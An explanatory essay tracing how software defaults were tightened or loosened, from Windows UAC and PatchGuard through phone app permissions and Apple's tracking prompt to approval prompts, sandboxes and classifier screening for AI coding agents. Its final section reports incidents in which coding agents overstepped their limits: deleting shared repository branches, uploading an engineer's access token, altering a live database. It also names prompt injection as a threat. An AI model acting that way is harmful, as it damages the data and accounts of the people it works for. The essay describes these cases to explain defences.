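A macro, an ActiveX control or a command pasted from a web page runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so the damage it can do depends on what that person's account can change. Before 2007, that account could change everything on most home computers, because Windows made the first account an *administrator*. An administrator can install software, switch off the firewall and alter any file. A *standard user* can run programs and change their own files and settings, but not those of the system or other people.

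Microsoft tried to enforce two separations in Windows Vista, released in 2007. *User Account Control* (UAC) prompted the user for approval before an everyday program could gain administrator rights. In the 64-bit editions, kernel patch protection stopped other companies' software from altering the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. Microsoft loosened UAC in the next version of Windows. It kept kernel patch protection despite complaints from antivirus makers, but their software could still run in the kernel, and in July 2024 a faulty update to one such product crashed millions of computers.

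### How the Vista prompt worked

Programs written for earlier versions of Windows often needed administrator rights for no good reason. Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote in his July 2009 article *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that Windows XP users needed these rights even to look at the time zone. Companies could give their staff standard accounts, though some programs then stopped working. Few people bothered to use standard accounts at home.

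When an administrator logs in, Windows Vista creates two *tokens*, which are records of what the user may do. One carries full administrator rights, and the other carries only a standard user's rights. Programs the administrator starts normally get the standard token. When the administrator opens an installer, which needs the full token, the screen dims and a dialogue asks whether to continue. If the administrator agrees, the installer runs with administrator rights and other programs keep the rights they had. A standard user sees a similar dialogue that asks for an administrator's password. The dimmed screen is a separate desktop belonging to the system, so a malicious program cannot draw a false publisher's name over the real one.

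The prompt also pressured software companies, because a program that required administrator rights now irritated its users every time they opened it. David Cross, a Microsoft manager responsible for UAC, told a security conference in April 2008 that Microsoft had put UAC into Vista to annoy users. Russinovich gave a milder account, in which the main goal was to get programs working with standard rights. He described the prompt as a convenience, because people who had to switch accounts to install something would switch once and never switch back.

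UAC did well by that measure. Fathi, who ran development of the core of Windows, gave the figures in *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post on Microsoft's Engineering Windows 7 blog. The number of programs and tasks causing prompts had fallen from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt had fallen from 50% to 33%, with a session ending when the user logged off or after 24 hours. Fathi noted that part of this second fall may have come from people installing less software as their computers aged.

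### What users and Apple made of it

Users hated the prompts. One complained to Microsoft about being repeatedly asked to confirm what they had just told the computer to do. According to CRN's *Windows 7 Testers Uncover UAC Security Issue*, some turned UAC off altogether. In an Apple television commercial, a bodyguard stands behind the character who plays the PC and interrupts the conversation to ask him to "cancel or allow" each remark. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008) mentions the commercial among the feature's troubles, and Fathi opened his post by asking "Has anyone seen a tv commercial about this feature?"

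Microsoft itself caused much of the irritation. Windows generated about 40% of the prompts, and after Vista's first service pack, Windows components accounted for 29 of the 50 most frequent ones. People who downloaded a program in Internet Explorer often got a warning from the browser and then another from UAC.

Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. This tendency to approve prompts without reading them as they accumulate is now called *approval fatigue*, and the makers of AI coding agents have encountered it too. A high approval rate is weak evidence of it, though, because most prompts came from software that people wanted, and someone who studied every dialogue would also have approved most of them. Stronger evidence comes from a Microsoft laboratory study in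 which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC dialogue, and some did not remember having seen one. With redesigned dialogues, the figure rose to 83%.

### The quieter default in Windows 7

Windows 7, released in October 2009, offered four UAC settings. The strictest was Vista's, and the loosest switched UAC off. The default, one step below Vista's, prompted when a program from outside Windows requested administrator rights, but no longer prompted for most changes the user made to Windows settings. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that customers wanted a better balance between control and the number of notifications.

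Microsoft let many Windows components gain administrator rights without asking the user. To qualify, an ordinary program had to carry the signature used for code that ships with Windows, sit in a folder that standard users could not alter, and be marked for automatic elevation. Microsoft excluded the command prompt because anyone can pass it a list of commands to carry out.

Other companies' programs could not qualify for the exemption, and neither could Microsoft's own Office. Users had been asking since Vista's test version for a way to exempt programs they opened every day. Russinovich replied that developers would then have their installers add the program to the list instead of fixing it. That reason is sound, but Microsoft still exempted its own components while keeping the prompts for other companies' software.

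DeVaan described the trial behind the choice in a February 2009 post, *Update on UAC*. Microsoft gave half the participants Vista's setting and half the new one. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions with Vista's setting and 4% with the new one. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how often Microsoft's malware remover had to clean their computers.

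The trial was good evidence about user irritation, but it was poor evidence about security because it used an early build of Windows 7 that few people had, so criminals had no reason yet to write malware for its default setting. DeVaan, the executive in charge of the core of Windows, promised to keep collecting data during the public test.

### "Not a security boundary"

A few weeks after the public test version came out, Long Zheng, who wrote the blog istartedsomething (2009), found a security flaw in the new default. Changing the UAC level counted as changing a Windows setting, so it no longer caused a prompt. Zheng and Rafael Rivera wrote a short script that switched UAC off by imitating a few key presses, without the user's involvement. Testers also reported that malware could gain administrator rights by attaching itself to one of the components that raise their own rights without a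 prompt.

DeVaan answered that neither report described a vulnerability, because the malicious program had to be running on the computer already, and Windows had other defences to keep it out. He added that "UAC is not a security boundary". Microsoft uses *security boundary* to mean a separation that it commits to defending, so it treats a way to bypass one as a flaw to fix.

Most readers who commented on his post wanted one more prompt, which would appear only when something tried to change the UAC level. One wrote that he did not mind if his son's friend took a drink from the fridge, but would like to know if the boy was removing the lock from the bedroom door. Another thought the prompt would be pointless because people give most installers administrator rights anyway, and a malicious installer could use those rights to change the setting directly.

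Microsoft gave way within days. *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* promised that changing the UAC level would need approval, much as changing a password requires the old one. The post quoted a reader who called this an easy decision on public-relations grounds, and said nobody at Microsoft wanted people to see Windows 7 as less secure than Vista. Concern for the product's reputation, which had helped to loosen UAC after Vista, now helped to tighten it slightly.

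Windows components could still gain administrator rights without a prompt. Zheng returned to the issue later in 2009, according to CRN's *Windows 7 UAC Still Contains Major Flaw*. Russinovich conceded that a program with standard rights could insert its own code into Explorer, the Windows file manager, and from there use a component that copies files with administrator rights. He argued that the new default was still no weaker than Vista's, because malware could get past Vista's prompts too. It could wait for the user to start an unsigned installer called Setup.exe and swap in a malicious file of the same name, and the prompt would look identical. It could also alter the user's personal settings, which programs with administrator rights still read.

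According to Russinovich, Microsoft originally wanted the prompt and its supporting mechanisms to form a real security boundary, but dropped that goal for usability and compatibility. This makes the change in Windows 7 look smaller, since malware could already get around Vista's strict default. But his claim that the two settings were equally secure goes too far, because malware on Vista still had to get the user to approve something, even if by trickery, while on Windows 7 it could get administrator rights without any click.

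Google Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, observes that once UAC was only a feature and not a security boundary, Microsoft no longer made it a priority to fix ways around it.

Commercial pressure is easier to see here than in the 2022 macro rollback. Microsoft's executives discussed customers' annoyance openly and had a rival's advertising in mind. But none of them mentioned lost sales, and Fathi's data supported a legitimate security reason for showing fewer prompts.

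### Administrator protection

Microsoft began a second attempt in the 2020s with a feature called *Administrator protection*. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, the Microsoft employee spoofy (2025) wrote that the feature's main priority was "a strong security boundary" between programs with and without administrator rights.

Administrator protection closes the gaps that Russinovich described. When a program needs administrator rights, Windows asks the user to confirm with a face, fingerprint or PIN. It then runs the program under a hidden account with its own files and settings, so malware that has altered the user's personal settings cannot affect the program. When the program ends, Windows destroys the token that gave it administrator rights. No component can gain these rights without asking the user, which reverses the default set in 2009.

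Google Project Zero (2026) found nine ways to bypass Administrator protection, and Microsoft fixed them all. Microsoft had more difficulty with compatibility. It released the feature in an optional update in October 2025 but had disabled it by 1 December because of a problem with an application. Another bypass received a formal vulnerability entry in June 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026) lists its severity as "high".

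Administrator protection began to reach users again on 27 August 2026, switched off by default. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) describes it as "not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft had earlier said that the hidden accounts made elevation a security boundary, but its documentation, *Administrator protection* (2026), revised on the day of the release, omits that wording. The regular September update also included the feature, according to Pureinfotech's *KB5124008 (build 26200.9445) for Windows 11 drops* (2026).

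Microsoft has not explained the change of status. Much as with Vista, it announced a boundary and then withdrew it, but this time it did so before most customers had the feature, and it left the feature off. Microsoft has also promised to move Windows to a "consent-first model" for both apps and AI agents while remaining committed to app compatibility, two aims it failed to reconcile in Vista.

### What kernel patch protection stopped

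Windows runs ordinary programs in *user mode*, where each has its own memory and must go through the kernel for anything else. If a game crashes, the other programs keep running. Code in *kernel mode* can reach all of the computer's memory and hardware. After a serious error there, Windows stops the machine and shows a blue screen, because continuing might corrupt the user's data. Other companies can add code to the kernel as *drivers*, which mostly operate hardware such as graphics cards.

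Antivirus makers wanted their software to run in the kernel too, because from there it could see every file a program tried to open and block it in time. Some makers altered the kernel itself. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel uses a table to find the code that opens files. An antivirus driver could replace that table entry with the address of its own code, which would inspect the file and then pass the request on. Malware used the same trick to hide its files, and two products that changed the same entry could crash the computer.

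Kernel patch protection, often called PatchGuard, checks the table and other important parts of the kernel at irregular intervals and stops the machine if anything has changed. Microsoft introduced it in 2005 for 64-bit Windows only, because too much existing software for 32-bit Windows depended on patching the kernel. The 64-bit version was new and needed new drivers anyway, so the strict rule would break less there. Most Vista users had the 32-bit edition and so did not have this protection.

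### The antivirus makers' complaint

In 2006 Symantec and McAfee, the two largest antivirus companies, objected that PatchGuard would disable some of their best protection, including features that stopped malware from turning off the antivirus program. Microsoft had also become their competitor that year, when it started selling its own security product, Windows Live OneCare. Both companies took their case to the European Commission, which was already in a long antitrust dispute with Microsoft, and McAfee bought a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times.

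Microsoft replied that PatchGuard also applied to its own products. Sophos, a smaller rival, weakened the complaint by saying that its software worked without patching the kernel. But the Commission's attention led Microsoft to agree in October 2006 to give security companies new, documented ways to do what they had done by patching. It delivered these with Vista's first service pack in 2008. PatchGuard remained in place, and antivirus drivers continued to run in the kernel. The antivirus makers' complaint resembled the CMA's later concern about Chrome and third-party cookies.

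In December 2009, as part of a wider settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft published an undertaking on *interoperability*, the ability of other companies' products to work with its own. In one passage, Microsoft promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products use and to make them available to competing products.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that many large organisations install on every computer. It includes a kernel driver that reads files of detection rules, which CrowdStrike sends out frequently. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a file with a rule that examined a twenty-first item of data, but the code supplying the data provided only twenty. The driver tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

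Because the driver loads early, many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed someone to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. The update took down 8.5 million Windows machines (The Verge, cited in Holwerda, 2025, *Microsoft is moving antivirus providers out of the Windows kernel*). Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone.

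PatchGuard did not help, because Falcon had not altered the kernel but had loaded as a driver signed by Microsoft. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in the design of Windows, told Channel Dive that Microsoft's signing and testing of drivers is "not bulletproof". Microsoft's tests covered the driver but not the rule files, which CrowdStrike could change at any time.

### Did the undertaking keep the kernel open?

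After the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally wall off its operating system as Apple does, because of its 2009 agreement with the European Commission. The Commission answered that Microsoft was free to adapt its security as long as it respected competition law, and that the company had never raised any security concern about this with the Commission.

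The undertaking requires Microsoft to give competitors equal access, but not necessarily access to the kernel. If Microsoft's Defender antivirus uses a kernel interface, competitors must be able to use it too. If Microsoft moved Defender out of the kernel and gave everyone the same interface in user mode, it would not have to give competitors kernel access. PatchGuard is a precedent, since it restricted Microsoft's products along with everyone else's and stayed in place despite the 2006 complaint. The equal access requirement also did not prevent Microsoft from making all security vendors, itself included, send updates to a few machines first, which would probably have contained the CrowdStrike failure.

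Microsoft's claim is still partly true. The undertaking ruled out the easiest way to close the kernel, which was to remove competitors' software and leave Defender in place. Microsoft would instead have had to build a replacement good enough for the whole industry. Apple had done this for the Mac in 2019, when it gave security companies an interface outside the kernel before phasing out most of their kernel code, but it had no large business selling security software to companies. Security vendors also had good reasons to stay in the kernel. An intruder with administrator rights can usually shut down an ordinary program, and since UAC was never a security boundary, vendors had to assume that intruders would get those rights.

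The undertaking made it harder for Microsoft to close the kernel, but did not forbid it. Microsoft had fifteen years to build a replacement, and finally acted because of the outage, not because the law changed.

### Leaving the kernel

In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a platform that lets antivirus products run in user mode, as ordinary apps do. Selected security companies got a private preview from July 2025. A similar mistake in a product that had moved entirely out of the kernel should crash that product and leave Windows running. According to Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft and its competitors are redesigning Windows and the security products together on an unprecedented scale.

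Microsoft also tightened the conditions for the companies that take part. SecurityWeek reports that they must test their incident response, release updates gradually and monitor for problems during each release. David Weston, the Microsoft executive in charge of Windows security, told CRN that a company that could not meet the requirements would lose its access. Microsoft therefore decides which of its competitors qualify, which could revive the complaints of 2006.

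The move was voluntary at first. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* described the platform as an optional alternative to the kernel, though Weston expected customer demand to move vendors to it quickly. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* pointed out that headlines about a ban were wrong, because Microsoft had not clearly committed to moving security products out of the kernel completely. At its Ignite conference that November, Microsoft announced that it was shifting antivirus enforcement to user mode and would set stricter requirements for signing drivers, according to Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025).

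In April 2026 Microsoft also began to block an older class of drivers that were allowed into the kernel with certificates from outside companies (Neowin's *Microsoft is changing a Windows kernel policy that's been around for decades* describes the plan). This closes one route into the kernel for old, poorly checked code, but it would not have stopped Falcon's driver, which Microsoft had signed itself.

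## App permissions on phones

Phones started with a stricter default than PCs, where a game could usually read the user's letters and tax returns. Android and Apple's iOS run each app in its own sandbox, with access to its own files and little else. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) explains that Android gives each app a separate user ID, as if it belonged to a different person sharing the same computer. An app can reach another app's data only through channels that the operating system controls.

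A fully confined app would not be much use on a phone, because a map needs the user's location and a messaging app needs the contact list. Both platforms therefore have *permissions*, each of which allows an app one kind of access outside its sandbox. Android 2.2, released in 2010, had 134 of them.

Apple and Google asked users for permission at different times. The iPhone showed a prompt when an app first tried to get the user's location, and the user could refuse and still use the app. Android showed the full list of permissions an app requested before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Google argued in its developer documentation that asking later would complicate the user experience and harm security, which was a reasonable worry after the prompts in Windows Vista. The list also suited developers, who could count on having every permission they had requested.

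Apple's permission prompts initially covered less than its later reputation suggests. King (2012), in *Smartphones and Privacy Expectations*, noted that both iPhone and Android apps could copy users' contact lists and photos, and that Apple and Google relied on contracts to limit how developers used them. In February 2012, a programmer discovered that Path, a social network, was uploading its iPhone users' address books without asking. Members of the US Congress wrote to Apple about it, and that September iOS 6 added prompts for contacts, calendars and photos.

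### Who read Android's list

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether Android's permission list worked as a warning. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. The next month they interviewed 25 more in a coffee shop near San Francisco and watched them install apps on their own phones. They did not reveal that they studied security, and asked participants to find an app for shopping coupons. After each participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

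| Behaviour in the coffee shop | Participants (of 24) |
| --- | --- |
| Looked at the permissions | 4 (17%) |
| Did not look, but knew they were there | 10 (42%) |
| Did not know they were there | 10 (42%) |

The researchers left out one person who had never installed an app without help. With so few participants, the true share of users who look at permissions when installing an app could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but 17.5% of survey respondents also reported looking at them during their last installation. Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. About 90% of apps displayed at least one permission warning, and one woman had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it.

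Few people understood the list either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, and about half the answers were at least partly right. Some of the errors came from Google's wording. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let an app place calls.

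Felt and colleagues concluded that the permission system was neither a total success nor a complete failure. A fifth of the people they interviewed could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Several had learned about an app's permissions from other users' reviews, so a few people who read permissions carefully may have protected some of those who didn't. But users who objected to one permission could not refuse it without giving up the app.

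### App Ops

Android 4.3, released in July 2013, contained a control panel called App Ops that let people install an app and then deny it access to their location or address book. EFF praised it that December as a huge step in the right direction, and then learned from readers that Google had just removed it in Android 4.4.2.

Google told EFF that App Ops was experimental, had been released by accident, and could break some apps. EFF was suspicious of this explanation and argued that Android could avoid most breakages by giving an app a fake location or an empty address book, and could warn developers that requests might fail. The update that removed App Ops also fixed security holes, so users had to choose between privacy and security.

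Google's claim that it released App Ops by accident is plausible. App Ops was not in Android's ordinary settings, and people reached it through a separate tool, which Threatpost's *Google Removes Privacy Regulation Feature from Android* calls AppOps Launcher. The compatibility problem was real but, as EFF argued, Google could have solved it. Google earned money from advertisements inside apps, and developers who sold advertising wanted location data, but Google mentioned neither in its statements about App Ops. EFF added that Apple had fixed this problem "years ago", which was true for location, but iPhone users had been able to deny apps access to their contacts for only fifteen months.

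### Run-time permissions and old apps

Google adopted something close to Apple's design in Android 6, released in October 2015. An app now had to ask for the camera, microphone, contacts or location when it needed them, and users could withdraw permission later. Google classed internet access as low-risk, so apps got it without a prompt and users could not refuse it. In 2013 the EFF had asked for a switch to turn off an app's internet access, pointing out that torch and wallpaper apps didn't need a connection. Many free apps needed one to load advertisements.

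Existing apps were not written to handle a refusal, and some would have crashed. Google therefore applied the new rule only to apps whose developers had declared that they were built for Android 6 or later. Other apps still got every permission on their list at installation, even on a new phone. The user could then turn permissions off in the settings, and Android would typically give the app empty data, much as EFF had suggested.

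This exemption protected honest developers who had not yet updated their apps, but it also let others avoid the prompts by declaring an old Android version. Google Play, the official app store, began requiring a recent version for new apps in August 2018 and for updates that November. Android 14, released in October 2023, ended the exemption after eight years by refusing to install apps that declared a version older than Android 6. Google explained that malware was using the old declaration to escape run-time permissions.

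### Shared storage

Shared storage was another large gap in Android's sandbox. Apps kept photos, downloads and many of their own files there, originally on a removable SD card. An app with permission to write to the card could read and change files that other apps had put there. Felt and colleagues asked 92 people about this permission, and only 14 fully understood it. While preparing the survey, the researchers themselves wrongly assumed that the photo library was protected, and later discovered that any app could view or edit it without permission.

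In 2019 Google planned to close the gap with *scoped storage*, a feature of Android 10 that would give each app its own part of the shared area and let it reach other files only through more limited means, such as a file picker. Developers of file managers, media players and backup tools objected that their apps would stop working or slow down. Google then let apps built for Android 10 opt out with one line in their configuration, and announced that scoped storage would become mandatory for every app the following year. But in Android 11 Google applied the rule only to apps built for that version, and Google Play did not require new apps to be built for it until August 2021.

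Google also created a broad permission, "All files access", for apps such as file managers, and reviewed which apps in its store could have it. Because the developers' complaints were about working products, the delay looks more like the slow withdrawal of `document.domain` than a concession to advertisers. The delay still left people's shared files exposed for about two more years.

### Facebook's friend permissions

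Facebook was also a platform, because other companies could build quizzes, games and music services on top of its accounts. By 2010 an app could ask a user for information about their friends as well, including the friends' birthdays, locations and the pages they had "liked". The friends did not have to install the app or approve the request. They could block this sharing in a setting called "Apps others use", but most categories of data were available by default.

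Access to friends' data attracted developers because a new social app is dull until a user's friends are on it. A music service could use the data to show what a user's friends listened to on the first day and suggest whom to invite. Such apps also gave people more reasons to stay logged in to Facebook. Facebook's permission dialogue offered little protection. Felt and colleagues cite a survey in which only a minority of people remembered seeing it, although they knew that a privacy researcher had made the app.

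Internal emails that a UK parliamentary committee published in December 2018 are unusually direct evidence of what Facebook's managers thought. In October 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, doubted that data leaks posed much strategic risk, writing "I think we leak info to developers" but adding that he could not think of a case where this had caused Facebook a real problem. In January 2013, when Twitter launched the video app Vine, a Facebook manager proposed cutting off its access to users' friend lists, and Zuckerberg replied "Yup, go for it." The emails came from a lawsuit by an app developer, and Facebook complained that they were a misleading selection. Even so, they show its managers giving access to user data to developers who helped Facebook and denying it to a competitor.

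In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would no longer get data about a user's friends unless those friends also used the app. New apps had to follow the rule immediately, and existing ones had until 30 April 2015. Facebook presented this as a privacy measure, though by then it had well over a billion users and needed outside developers less. It later told Congress that it had given about 60 companies extra time to comply.

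The year's grace kept the permission open while the best-known abuse was going on, though it did not cause that abuse. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Through them he obtained data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate, or roughly 320 for each person who took the quiz. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that wanted to target advertisements at voters based on their personality. Passing it on broke Facebook's rules, but he had collected it by using the permission as Facebook designed it.

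The profiles probably did not change many votes, but users lost privacy regardless, and Facebook could not retrieve the data by closing the permission. In 2015 it demanded that the data be deleted, and accepted assurances that it had been. The scandal broke in March 2018, and in July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for this and other privacy failures. The fine was about a month's revenue and came nine years after the permission had begun to attract developers.

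### How Meta and Yandex linked browsers to apps

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later found a way across a boundary it did not control. Vlummens and colleagues discovered that apps from Meta and the Russian company Yandex were linking people's activity in Android browsers to their identities in apps. Meta's version worked roughly as follows.

1. A man opens Instagram, where he is logged in, and then switches to his browser. In the background, the app starts listening for connections from other programs on the phone.
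2. He visits a shoe shop whose page contains the Meta Pixel, a script that shops use to measure their advertising. The script sets a first-party cookie with an arbitrary number and reports the number and the page to Meta.
3. The script also sends the number to *localhost*, the address that a device uses to reach itself. Instagram receives it there.
4. Instagram sends the number to Meta's servers from his account, and Meta can now attach the visit to his name.

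Clearing cookies, using a private window or hiding location with a VPN would not have prevented this tracking. Yandex's method sent data in the opposite direction. Its apps gave identifiers, including the phone's advertising ID, to a script in the browser, which forwarded them to Yandex. Neither company needed a permission beyond internet access, which Android grants without asking the user. The browser and the app both stayed within their sandboxes while each company's script and app exchanged identifiers.

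Yandex had done this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. In April 2025, the researchers imitated an Android phone in the United States and visited the 100,000 most popular websites. They found 17,368 sites that contacted localhost by the method Meta was then using, nearly all because of Meta's script. Another 1,379 contacted localhost through ordinary web requests, mostly because of Yandex's script. On about three-quarters of the sites with Meta's script, the connection began before the visitor agreed to any cookies. Yandex's earlier, unencrypted version also let any other app listening on the same channel learn which sites the person visited.

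The companies' reasons are not documented, but both sell advertising, and the link would help them show which advertisements led to purchases. Web developers who noticed the strange connections in 2024 asked about them on Meta's forum and got no answer. Yandex's apps waited about three days after installation before listening for connections, which made the behaviour hard to catch in a test lasting minutes. Both companies stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. Meta said it had paused the feature while it discussed a possible misunderstanding of Google's policies.

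Browser makers had begun to react before then. In May 2025, after the researchers warned them privately, Chrome's engineers announced they would disable the technique Meta was using. Within weeks, Meta's script was using a related one. Chrome then blocked the specific channels the two companies used, and DuckDuckGo added missing Yandex addresses to its blocklist. Brave, a browser that advertises privacy, had already blocked part of the traffic.

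In October 2025, Chrome 142 added a more general defence, which asks the user's permission when a website tries to connect to the device itself or to other devices on the local network. As of January 2026, it covered Meta's later methods only if the user turned on an experimental option, and Vlummens and colleagues found further ways around it. They also worried that people would not understand the prompt. iPhones allowed such connections too, but the researchers saw no sign that either company used them there, probably because iOS makes it hard for an app to keep listening in the background.

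### App Tracking Transparency

Apple had meanwhile tightened the rules on tracking between apps. Since 2012 each iPhone had carried an advertising identifier, a number that any app could read and that worked like a third-party cookie. Users could limit its use in the settings, but few did. With *App Tracking Transparency* (ATT), Apple reversed the default, so that apps could read the identifier only if the user gave permission.

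Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* that an app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites must display a prompt with two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Unless the user allows tracking, the app receives a string of zeros instead of the phone's advertising identifier. Apple's rules also forbid apps from using substitutes, such as matching people by email address, and from withholding features from those who refuse. Apple can block access to the identifier in software, but it has to police compliance with these other rules.

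Apple announced ATT in June 2020, postponed it that September after developers and advertisers objected, and enforced it from 26 April 2021. Rijo cites an estimate that the share of US users whom apps could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. Meta expected to lose $10 billion in revenue in the first year, according to *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (Dachwitz, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. This tightening was large and fast compared with the slow changes to Android, and Apple made it knowing that some of the most popular apps on its platform would lose money.

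### The competition cases

Apple also sells advertising, mainly in its App Store. It does not show the ATT prompt for its own ads because it defines tracking as combining data from different companies, and its ads use data from its own services. Apple did not ask permission for these ads until September 2021, when it added a separate prompt for "personalised ads".

French advertising and publishing associations complained about ATT in October 2020, before it started. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. According to Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, the authority did not object to ATT's purpose, but found its implementation neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law, so apps had to ask for consent again in their own dialogue, which meant users had to agree twice but refuse only once. This hurt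 small publishers most, because Meta and Google had plenty of data from their own services. France's privacy regulator advised that small changes would fix the problem without weakening users' protection. Apple appealed, and as of April 2026 the Paris court had not ruled on the merits (*Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*). Italy fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025.

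The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), objected that Apple's prompt for other companies steered people towards refusing, while the one for its own advertising steered them towards agreeing. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), considered the button order particularly damning. Apple put the refusal at the top when another company asked and at the bottom when Apple did.

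Apple warned in 2025 that lobbying might force it to withdraw ATT from the European Union, as MacRumors reported in *Germany Considering Apple's App Tracking Transparency Changes* (2025). Instead, it settled with the Bundeskartellamt in August 2026. Under the terms reported in PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple will remove the raised-hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt, and apps will get up to 4,000 characters to argue for personalised advertising, where Apple had prescribed a sentence or two. The case ended without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law, but ZAW (2026), the German advertising association, claimed that the authority had confirmed the core of its complaint and that there were now grounds to claim damages.

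According to *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026), the new prompt will arrive with iOS 27.2 and replace the standard one in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania. Apps throughout the EU will also be able to ask again a year after a user refuses. Apple is keeping its strict default, under which an app receives only zeros in place of the device's advertising identifier until the user agrees, but users will probably face more pressure to agree. Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, denied that the aim was to raise consent rates.

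These complaints resembled the ones about Chrome and third-party cookies. The outcomes differed because the authorities accepted that Apple may protect privacy beyond what the law requires, and Apple still wanted to do so.

### When strictness pays

ATT is evidence against the idea that competition for developers always loosens defaults. In the model from the first section, a vendor loosens a default when its gain exceeds its share of the harm. Apple gained little from letting other companies track people. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app, but the Bundeskartellamt found that it generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. The costs of a strict default therefore fell mostly on others.

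There is little sign that ATT pushed publishers from advertising to payments, on which Apple earns a commission, though some critics suspected that this was one of Apple's aims. A four-year study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, summarised by PPC Land, compared Apple's store with Google's and found that ATT made an app only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price. Apple may have gained more from advertisers who moved their budgets to the App Store, but that gain is harder to separate from the general growth of its advertising business.

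Apple told the Bundeskartellamt that App Tracking Transparency (ATT) helps to position it as a company that protects data well. This is believable because iPhone owners see the prompt, with the name of the app requesting permission to track them. ATT therefore avoids the problem of Akerlof's used cars, where buyers cannot see quality. By contrast, hardly anyone can see whether a browser isolates its processes. Apple also had little reason to fear that developers would leave. The Bundeskartellamt found that app publishers earn up to 60% of their revenue through Apple's distribution system, so even Meta accepted the rule and stayed.

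Google could technically have done the same on Android, but it sells advertising in other companies' apps and would have borne much of the cost itself. An Android app that wants the advertising identifier still only has to declare a permission at installation, and the phone does not prompt the user. Each company chose the default that suited how it makes money, though two companies are too few to prove that revenue explains the difference.

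## Approval prompts and sandboxes in AI coding agents

A phone app starts out confined and must request more access. A *coding agent*, an AI agent that writes and tests software, usually runs on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions, as macros and ActiveX controls did. Its maker then adds limits. In 2026, several makers stopped relying mainly on users to approve the agent's actions and had a second AI model decide instead.

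Suppose a woman asks an agent to find out why the checkout page of her company's online shop fails a test. The agent reads the code, edits a file and reruns the test by sending commands to the *shell*, a program that lets people control a computer by typing. Through the shell, the agent can also reach her other projects, the keys and passwords on her disk, and her company's internal servers. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, warns in *YOLO Mode* (2026) that an agent can use those keys to publish code and call outside services in her name.

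### What has gone wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do damage. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Prompt injection may redirect it. Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice.

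Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness. In a similar case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, although it could have belonged to someone else.

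The agents already had the access they needed to do these things. Like Tymshare's compiler, they used it for a purpose that the person who granted it had not intended. Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents there were or what they cost, so the log is evidence of the kinds of damage that occur but not of how often they occur.

### Three ways to limit an agent

Suppose the agent working on the checkout page needs to download a missing package of ready-made code. With permission prompts, it shows the woman the command and waits for her answer. In a sandbox without network access, the operating system blocks the connection, however the agent words the command, until someone allows an exception. With screening, a second model called a *classifier* judges whether the command is safe and fits her request.

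Approval prompts work only if people read them. A sandbox applies the same rules every time, but it can't determine whether a user wanted the agent to update a live online shop or only to test it. A classifier can use the user's instructions to make that distinction, but it will sometimes be wrong.

Companies can combine these methods. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex, its coding agent, in a sandbox with restricted network access, and a second model reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox.

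### The defaults in late 2026

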